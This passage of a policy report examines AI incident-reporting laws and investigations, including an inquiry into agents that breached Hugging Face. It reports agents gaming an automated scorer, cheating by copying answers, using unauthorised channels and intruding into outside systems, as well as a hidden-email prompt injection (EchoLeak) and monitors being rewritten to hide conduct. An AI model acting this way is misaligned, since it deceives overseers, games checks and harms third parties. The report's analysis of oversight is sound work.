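| Access to the model | Settings needed to run it again | Secure access to the same version in the same conditions | Would it delete the records again? |

SB 53's four required items include almost none of this. A developer could meet the duty to describe the incident by writing "an agent deleted customer records, and a patient was hurt." The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more, including a root cause analysis. But when Ezell and colleagues examined its third draft, the EU had not described how a company should conduct that analysis or what information to use.

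A log of changes to a model can determine whether investigators find the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and it began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, so an outsider with only a description of the flattery would have had very little chance of finding it.

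Ezell and colleagues also discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft then fixed the flaw. Readers can't tell from the public notices why the model obeyed. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to tell which happened and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

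Sometimes an investigator has to run the model again to understand why it misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the model stopped when it was also told what to do if the tool failed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by copying known answers into its solution. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of cheating, and the post interprets this as a sign that the cheating came from poor judgment. That result is harder to interpret, because a model might also behave better when it expects somebody to read its notes. In both tests, the original logs alone would have supported the more alarming explanation.

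### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose to involve outside organisations. It announced on 29 July that it was working with METR and Redwood Research on its models' behaviour, and with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike on the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found and what they could not examine.

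The three investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and interviewed nine researchers. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially, so an inquiry that ended after two days would have produced a noticeably worse account.

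OpenAI first explained the attack by saying that its models were looking for the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the required way. Other developers can use this lesson immediately by checking which tasks are impossible before they set thousands of agents to work on them.

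The investigators could not see several important things:

- They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.
- They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards there since May.
- They did not follow the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.
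- They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and depended on the data it gave them.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked a removal. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of its computing credits, which few outside researchers could have afforded.

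They needed those credits because there was too much evidence for people to read. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, each would be about 750,000 words long and take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to read them all, and many of the real transcripts were several times longer.

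The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained errors that they missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The federal practices published in October recommend cross-checking with a different family of models, which would reduce this risk. An agency investigating a similar incident will face the same amount of evidence, so it will need computing power and people who can check AI analysis, as well as legal powers.

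### Voluntary and compulsory investigation

After the breach, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

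GovAI wants the law to require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants developers to be required to plan repairs, someone to check that the repairs are made, and the lessons to reach the rest of the industry. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent AI incident investigation agency in 2024, partly because transport safety boards had turned findings about root causes into safety measures.

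The Hugging Face inquiry is a strong argument for making independent investigations compulsory. OpenAI set the period under review, and the agreement excluded the question of whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. A company under suspicion should not choose which questions an investigator may ask. The next developer might also refuse an investigation, and no law discussed here would clearly force it to accept an independent investigator after every serious incident.

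But cooperation was also valuable. OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming, and the company supplied more data whenever the first data was inadequate. If an investigation could lead directly to a fine, lawyers might sit in on every interview. Aviation addresses this problem by separating investigators from the officials who impose penalties, and AI investigations could do the same.

Investigative capacity is a harder problem. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. If three people spent six weeks on each, the work would take 792 person-weeks, or nearly 16 years for one person working 50 weeks a year. A compulsory scheme would have to select a few cases, and could sensibly start with break-ins to outsiders' systems. Lawmakers could already require that the investigator, not the company, chooses the dates and may examine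 the company's own decisions. They could not sensibly prescribe the method, because investigators are still developing it.

Developers also share lessons privately. Under an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to frontier models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) rightly argues that the right people need timely notice of information they can act on. However, Anthropic began searching its old test records two days after OpenAI's public statement, and nothing the companies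 had shared privately before then had prompted that search.

### What studies of other reporting duties found

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called incident reporting "a proven safety mechanism" when it urged the UK government to adopt it for AI. A reporting duty might help people respond faster, help others learn from a failure, or deter carelessness, because companies would have to admit the result. Evidence for one of these benefits doesn't establish the others, so whether the claim is true depends on which benefit is meant.

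*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) examines US state laws that require organisations to tell people when their personal data has leaked. It uses identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the study could compare changes in states that had one with changes in states that did not, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent.

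The benefit is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The true effect might be larger, because people who learn of a breach may be more likely to complain, which would hide some of the improvement. The study also cannot fully establish whether companies protected data better to avoid an embarrassing letter or customers who received the letter protected themselves.

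A study of drinking water better isolates the deterrent effect of reporting. A 1998 federal rule made American water suppliers report on water quality to their customers every year, but only the larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Customers could do little to prevent violations, so the most likely explanation is that suppliers disliked mailing bad news to everyone they served.

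Both of these duties required companies to inform the people affected, whereas California's incident reports are confidential. Developers therefore have far less embarrassment to avoid, so neither result is good evidence that SB 53 deters anyone. Confidentiality may make reports more candid, which helps learning, and lawmakers have to weigh that benefit against deterrence. They could recover some deterrence by publishing a named account of each incident after the developer has fixed the weakness.

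Evidence on whether hospitals learn from reports is less encouraging. Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, must track harm to patients and analyse its causes. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department checked what hospitals had done about 293 cases in which Medicare patients had come to harm in hospital. Staff had reported 40 of the cases. Hospitals investigated 28 and changed their policies or practices after 5, fewer than 2 per cent of the total.

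When staff did not report an event, it was usually because they did not realize it was something to report. The inspector general therefore recommended a list of potentially reportable events, which supports using clearly defined events as the trigger for AI reports. But more learning was lost after reporting, because only one in eight of the 40 harms that staff did report led to a change. A legislature that improved only the trigger and the deadline would not have fixed this problem.

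CSET draws a related lesson from health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. This supports using a standard form, but it does not show whether hospitals would act on better data.

Medicines provide some evidence on whether reports lead to action. *Post-marketing Withdrawal of 462 Medicinal Products* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of harmful reactions. In about 72 per cent of cases, the evidence for withdrawal consisted of reports about individual patients. These reports helped to remove dangerous products, but the median delay between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal was six years.

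When an AI agent breaks into a company, the best response is much simpler than withdrawing a medicine. The victim changes its passwords and fixes the security gap. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so the benefit of a warning is clear without a statistical study. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to warn victims. A duty to warn them directly would secure this benefit more reliably than a report to an agency that might not pass the warning on.

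### Why nobody has measured the effect on frontier AI

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. The reports are confidential, and there may be almost none of them. Researchers also lack a comparison group, since California, New York and the EU regulate largely the same few developers.

Counting reported incidents would mislead officials about whether the law reduces harm. Suppose developers cause 40 intrusions in the year before a law takes effect and detect a quarter of them, so officials hear of 10. The law then makes developers monitor better. The next year there are only 30 intrusions, but developers detect half and report 15. Reports have risen by 50 per cent while intrusions have fallen by 25 per cent, so someone who saw only the reports would probably conclude that the law had failed.

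Officials could measure each benefit more directly. To measure response, they could record how long victims take to secure their systems after a developer discovers an intrusion. Deterrence is harder to measure, but auditors could run the same safety checks at every developer each year and see whether the results improve. Those results would not depend on how many incidents companies choose to report.

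Learning may be the easiest to test because there are so few developers. The Hugging Face inquiry showed that impossible tasks can push agents towards cheating. The AI Office could ask every developer whether it now screens its tests for such tasks, and when it started. If most had done so before the inquiry, they learned little from its report. If several started in September and can show the change in their records, an investigation at one company made the others safer.

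## Whether the rule still fits as models change

A reporting law written in 2025 will still bind developers in 2030 unless it is amended. Some parts should need little change by then. A company can send a short notice to a named office within 72 hours whatever its model can do. A duty to keep records should last nearly as well if the wording is broad. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of current agents may not be good enough for tracing an incident, so a rule that listed particular kinds of log would soon be incomplete. Requiring a time-stamped record of every action would avoid that problem.

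Other parts depend on what AI was like when they were written. They determine which companies must report, what they must report, and which events are exempt.

### A line drawn in computing power

California's law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth as many. If 10,000 chips each did a thousand trillion useful operations a second, they would reach the EU threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116.

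Much of the appeal of training compute as a threshold is that a company can work it out before training begins. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that Bommasani and colleagues thought it might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, reports that EU lawmakers began with a technology-neutral definition of AI systems and added compute thresholds after models such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

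A fixed compute threshold covers more companies every year as chips get cheaper. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects more to cross it. The EU's lower threshold already poses this problem. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

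The same number also misses more each year, because developers learn to get equal ability from less computing. Suppose they need a third as many operations each year to match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026:

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
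| 2028 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

On these assumptions, California's threshold would miss a model of the same ability after one year and the EU's after three. The real rate is uncertain, but even if the number of training operations needed for that ability only halved each year, the EU threshold would miss such a model after five years. Models also gain ability in ways that training operations don't measure, for example by reasoning for longer before they answer or by using better tools.

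Some models below the threshold already pose risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's 2025 models fell under 10²⁶, although US government testers found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Poor safeguards matter less in a weaker model, so a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 is more worrying. According to Matias and Zhang, researchers there showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads between devices, and that this worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer required to report it.

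California's legislators knew about this weakness. A finding in AGORA's copy of SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be needed. The act encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

The rule also leaves a gap for models that one company trains and another alters. A frontier developer is a person or company that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Suppose a large company publishes the weights of such a model, and a firm of ten people removes the safeguards and runs it on its own servers. If the altered model then injures somebody, the small firm probably has no duty to report, because it used very little computing power. The large company may have a duty to report, but it cannot see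 what happened.

California's other threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, determines which developers can be fined for not reporting. An earlier draft set it at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Revenue is a poor guide to risk, since a company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before selling anything. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because they "may inadvertently ignore key players".

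Moving the compute threshold can't solve both problems. Raising it excludes ordinary models but also more of the efficient ones that are dangerous, while lowering it covers more of both. Article 51 of the AI Act reduces the difficulty by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. The Code's drafters also wanted a quick way for providers of unremarkable models above the threshold to contest the presumption. California's law has neither mechanism.

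Matias and Zhang would look instead at a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. Those qualities are closer to what makes an agent dangerous, but a developer cannot measure them in advance, and any customer can change them by connecting the model to a new tool.

A duty to report incidents may not need a compute threshold. Thresholds spare small companies from standing obligations, such as writing a safety framework every year, but a duty to report break-ins requires very little of a company until one happens. The US rule on reporting aircraft accidents covers a private pilot's two-seater as well as an airliner. Lawmakers could likewise require anyone whose AI agent enters an outsider's system without permission to report it, and keep the compute threshold for everything else. Small firms would often miss their own incidents, and officials would receive more reports,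 but the rule would no longer depend on a number that can become too high or too low as models change.

### Outcomes and behaviour

A law can define a reportable event by what happened in the world, such as a death or an intrusion, or by what the model did, such as deceiving its developer. The next table applies five triggers from the laws and bills described earlier to three kinds of AI. The last kind is still partly hypothetical, but Singer and colleagues say California will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

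| Trigger | Chatbot of 2023 | Agent of 2026 | System that does much of its developer's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | Clear, but hard to link to a conversation | Clear, and logs may show the link | Clear, but a later model that the system helped to build may cause it |
| Intrusion into an outsider's system | Hardly arises, because the chatbot only writes text | Clear from server logs | Clear from server logs |
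| Deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring | Hardly arises, since most false statements are errors | Sometimes clear, as with faked logs | Often unclear, because the system may write the logs as part of its job |
| Evading oversight | Hardly arises | Clear if the agent ignores an order to stop | Often unclear, because people may have asked it to redesign the controls |
| Ability to speed up AI development by itself | No | Debatable | Permanently yes |

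The outcomes keep their meaning across all three columns. A hospital can tell whether a stranger has been in its network, whether the year is 2023 or 2030. The meaning of deception and evasion changes much more, because those categories depend on people running the monitoring and the model being monitored. If a research system rewrites a monitor so that it raises half as many flags, the system may have removed false alarms, as instructed, or hidden its own conduct. The wording of the law would not help an engineer tell which, so she would have to check the new monitor on old cases.

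The last trigger, from Moran's bill, is a model that can speed up AI development. Once a company has such a model, the trigger is met every day, so it no longer identifies a specific event. Capabilities like this belong in a regular assessment, such as the quarterly summaries that California already requires from large developers.

Outcome triggers can become broader without any change in wording. Suppose 1,000 people die in a hospital each year and an AI system plays some part in the care of 1 per cent of them. Staff then have to check 10 deaths to see whether the system contributed. If AI's share rises to 90 per cent, they have to check 900, though the systems may be no more dangerous. The EU's wording, "directly or indirectly", would make this a heavy burden, so the phrase will eventually need a limit, such as a requirement that the system malfunctioned or exceeded its permissions.

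"Without permission" could also become harder to apply. If one company's agent asks another company's agent for a customer file and receives it, the transfer involves no break-in, yet no person has agreed to it. A law could address this by basing permission on what the people in charge had authorised their agents to share.

The more serious weakness is the delay described earlier, which automated research could lengthen. A flaw that one model passes to its successor might injure nobody for a year, and a list of outcomes alone, though easy to apply, would miss it. Lawmakers therefore need some behaviour triggers, but they should expect to rewrite them often. The boundary crossings suggested earlier, such as altering a record or continuing to run after an order to stop, fall between outcome and behaviour triggers, although even "altering a record" will need new wording once models keep the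 records.

### Exceptions that can grow

SB 53 exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. In 2025, a safety team ran such tests occasionally. An AI system that designs and runs its developer's tests could run thousands a day, and much of what happens inside the company would then take place in or near a test. Suppose this system tests whether a new model lies, and the system falsifies the results. The test was meant to elicit lies from the new model, not from the system running it, so the exemption should not apply, but a company's lawyer could argue otherwise. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to the model that the company named as the test's subject before the test began.

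The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes a model's information if the public can get similar information from "a source other than a foundation model". In 2025 a developer could point to a textbook or a web page. As models write more of what is online, developers will find it harder to show that a page about, say, growing a pathogen did not come from a model. A fixed cutoff date for sources would help, since a developer could more easily show that a text was public before 2023 than that a person wrote it.

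### When software does the discovering

SB 53's 15-day clock starts on "discovering" an incident, a word that was already vague when people read the alerts and is vaguer with automated monitoring. Developers now also use classifiers, which automatically sort a model's inputs and outputs, and slower monitors that review the logs. Sidhu and colleagues expect the burden of alerts to make it harder to keep monitoring sensitive as these systems grow, so companies will have good reason to let AI review the alerts too.

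Suppose an AI reviewer marks a flag as a confirmed break-in and puts it in a queue, and an engineer opens the queue three weeks later. If "discovering" requires a person to know, the 15 days start when she opens it, and a company can delay its deadlines by employing fewer engineers. If the AI reviewer's confirmation counts as discovery, the report is already six days late when she opens the queue.

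The time limit for human review proposed earlier for serious flags would solve this if it started when the automated reviewer marked a flag as likely, giving the company, say, two days to have a person review the case. But the limit would not help with flags that the reviewer wrongly closed. Staff could look for those by rereading 20 closed flags at random each day. If the reviewer closes 1,000 flags a day and is wrong about 5 of them, staff would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a mistake on any given day and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within a month. They would then know the reviewer was unreliable and could recheck the other closed flags.

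This check is weaker when the reviewer is the same as the system under review, or closely related to it. Matias and Zhang write that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. A person who rereads a closed flag may also not understand the work well enough to spot a problem. An intrusion is again the easiest case, because the outsider's server logs don't depend on the developer's monitoring.

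### How fast each law can change

| Device | Who decides | What it can change | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's yearly review | Department of Technology recommends, Legislature decides | Which developers and models the law covers | About 19 months from the end of public comment, at best |
| California's power to accept a federal standard | Cal OES | Replaces the state's reporting requirements for companies that opt in | Depends on a suitable federal standard |
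| EU delegated acts | European Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | The compute threshold and related benchmarks | Three months for objections, after the Commission acts |
| Review of the Code of Practice | AI Office and the drafters it appoints | The events that signatories report | Every two years, if the Commission follows the drafters' advice |
| New York rulemaking | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Details that the statute leaves open | Usually at least 60 days of public comment |
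| Expiry date in the federal package | Congress | The override of state laws | Three years |

California's review begins with a report to the Legislature, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In the first round of comments, the California Department of Technology would consider only those received before 1 June 2026, six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. If legislators pass a bill based on the report in 2027, the change will ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

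The review would not have covered that breach anyway, because the department may recommend changes only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act provides no regular review of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which are likely to need it more. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These aims are sensible, but they favour a single number over a judgment about what a model can do.

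An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly committee lists removing that power among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Changing coverage by regulation would probably have been quicker than passing a new statute, but it would also have let the official who enforces the law's penalties extend the law.

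Cal OES can accept a federal standard without asking the Legislature, and California would then follow any federal improvement automatically. A company that opted in would violate SB 53 if it failed to meet the federal standard, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it. The federal practices of October 2026 would be a doubtful candidate, because they only invite companies to share details of control incidents. If a federal standard later became weaker than California's, Cal OES would have to withdraw its acceptance.

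The EU has a faster power and has been slow to use it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The history of the 10²⁵ figure is a test of that duty:

- **Early 2025:** DeepSeek's success leads EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.
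- **July 2025:** the Commission plans to brief member states in September. France and Germany want a higher figure, and experts including Yoshua Bengio support revising it and letting companies rebut the presumption, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports.
- **February 2026:** an internal note puts a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gives codes of practice and the criteria for systemic risk a lower one (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)).
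- **April 2026:** the Commission has not committed itself to an update.
- **July 2026:** the figure is still 10²⁵.

Late in that period, the EU's legislature amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025 and they took effect on 27 July 2026, so the full legislative process finished while a simpler procedure for changing one number had produced nothing. The amendments mostly postponed duties on high-risk systems and left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A legal power to update is evidently not enough if nobody has the job of using it. The Code's drafters made a similar complaint in 2025, writing that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a dedicated unit.

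Delegated acts also can't change the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code is the more promising instrument for new kinds of event, and the cybersecurity breach is already an example. The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it regularly and making emergency changes only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office can issue guidance and talk to the companies. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The European Commission has called its own regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

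New York's oversight office could fill in details by regulation, such as what a report must contain or what counts as a reasonable belief, but it could not replace the statute's definition of an incident. The law has not taken effect, so nobody can say how quickly the office will work.

### Expiry dates and federal override

Congress may override these rules. According to Saxena, the package that includes the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but not state rules on the use of AI. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. They had not yet published any text.

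An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, which is useful when nobody knows how long the rule will fit. But it can also bring back old rules. If the override began in January 2027 and lapsed in January 2030, the state laws would generally become enforceable again. California would return to a threshold and a list of incidents written in 2025, unless its legislators had updated the law while it was unenforceable. A better expiry clause would end the old definitions only when new ones were ready, and require an agency to propose the new ones a year ahead.

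### Is an updatable list enough?

A common answer to these problems is to put the duty to report in a statute and the details in an annex that an agency can revise. The statute would require companies to report listed events to a named office by a deadline. Aviation does roughly this, and its lists of reportable events have changed repeatedly while the duty stayed the same. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* similarly argues that the AI Act as a whole can remain relevant as the technology changes because its framework is based on risks and objectives.

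Sceptics can reply that a duty to "report the events on the list" is stable only because it has so little content. The disputes over loss of control, deception and near misses would move into the annex, and an agency would find them no easier to settle than a legislature did. That is true, but an agency can correct a bad definition sooner than a legislature can, and some of the work can begin before the disputes are settled. Companies can keep logs, report break-ins and appoint someone to handle reporting, and officials can learn to interpret the reports. Still, putting the definitions in an annex does not give an agency the expertise or the will to revise them, and the EU's threshold shows how easily an agency can leave a number unchanged.

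Repeated revision also makes compliance harder, because a developer writes its monitoring software and trains its staff around the list and can be fined if it misses a change. Companies may also learn to put off preparing for new rules. The EU postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so a company that had prepared on time gained little over one that hadn't. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that these changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

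A fixed text can also leave companies unsure of their duties. After Newsom signed SB 53, Lawfare warned that terms such as "frontier model" could bring years of uncertainty if officials left enforcement actions and lawsuits to clarify them. A company may understand its duties better under a clear list that changes every January than under a vague phrase that never changes.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that revisions also make it harder to compare one year with the next. If a new list adds break-ins, the number of reports will rise even if AI has become safer. An agency can avoid most of this by keeping a few core events unchanged, adding new ones under new numbers, and publishing separate totals. It could add events on one fixed date a year and impose no fines for a new event during its first six months.

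New York and Illinois follow California's definition, so if one state revised its list, the others would still have the old one. SB 53 itself contains two versions. The whistleblower chapter counts stolen weights if the theft leads to property damage, while the reporting chapter counts them only if somebody dies or is injured. The mismatch does little harm now, because the whistleblower version helps to decide which employees are protected, but it shows how easily two copies can come to differ. Each law could prevent this by adopting one shared annex by reference, though each state would have to trust whoever wrote it.

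The list of reportable events is harder to revise when more companies have to follow it. If 10 developers are covered, an official can explain a change to all of them on one call, and frequent revision is easy. If an outdated threshold brings in 200 companies, many without a safety team, the same revision requires legal review and software changes at each one. An agency that neglects the threshold will therefore also find it harder to keep the list up to date.
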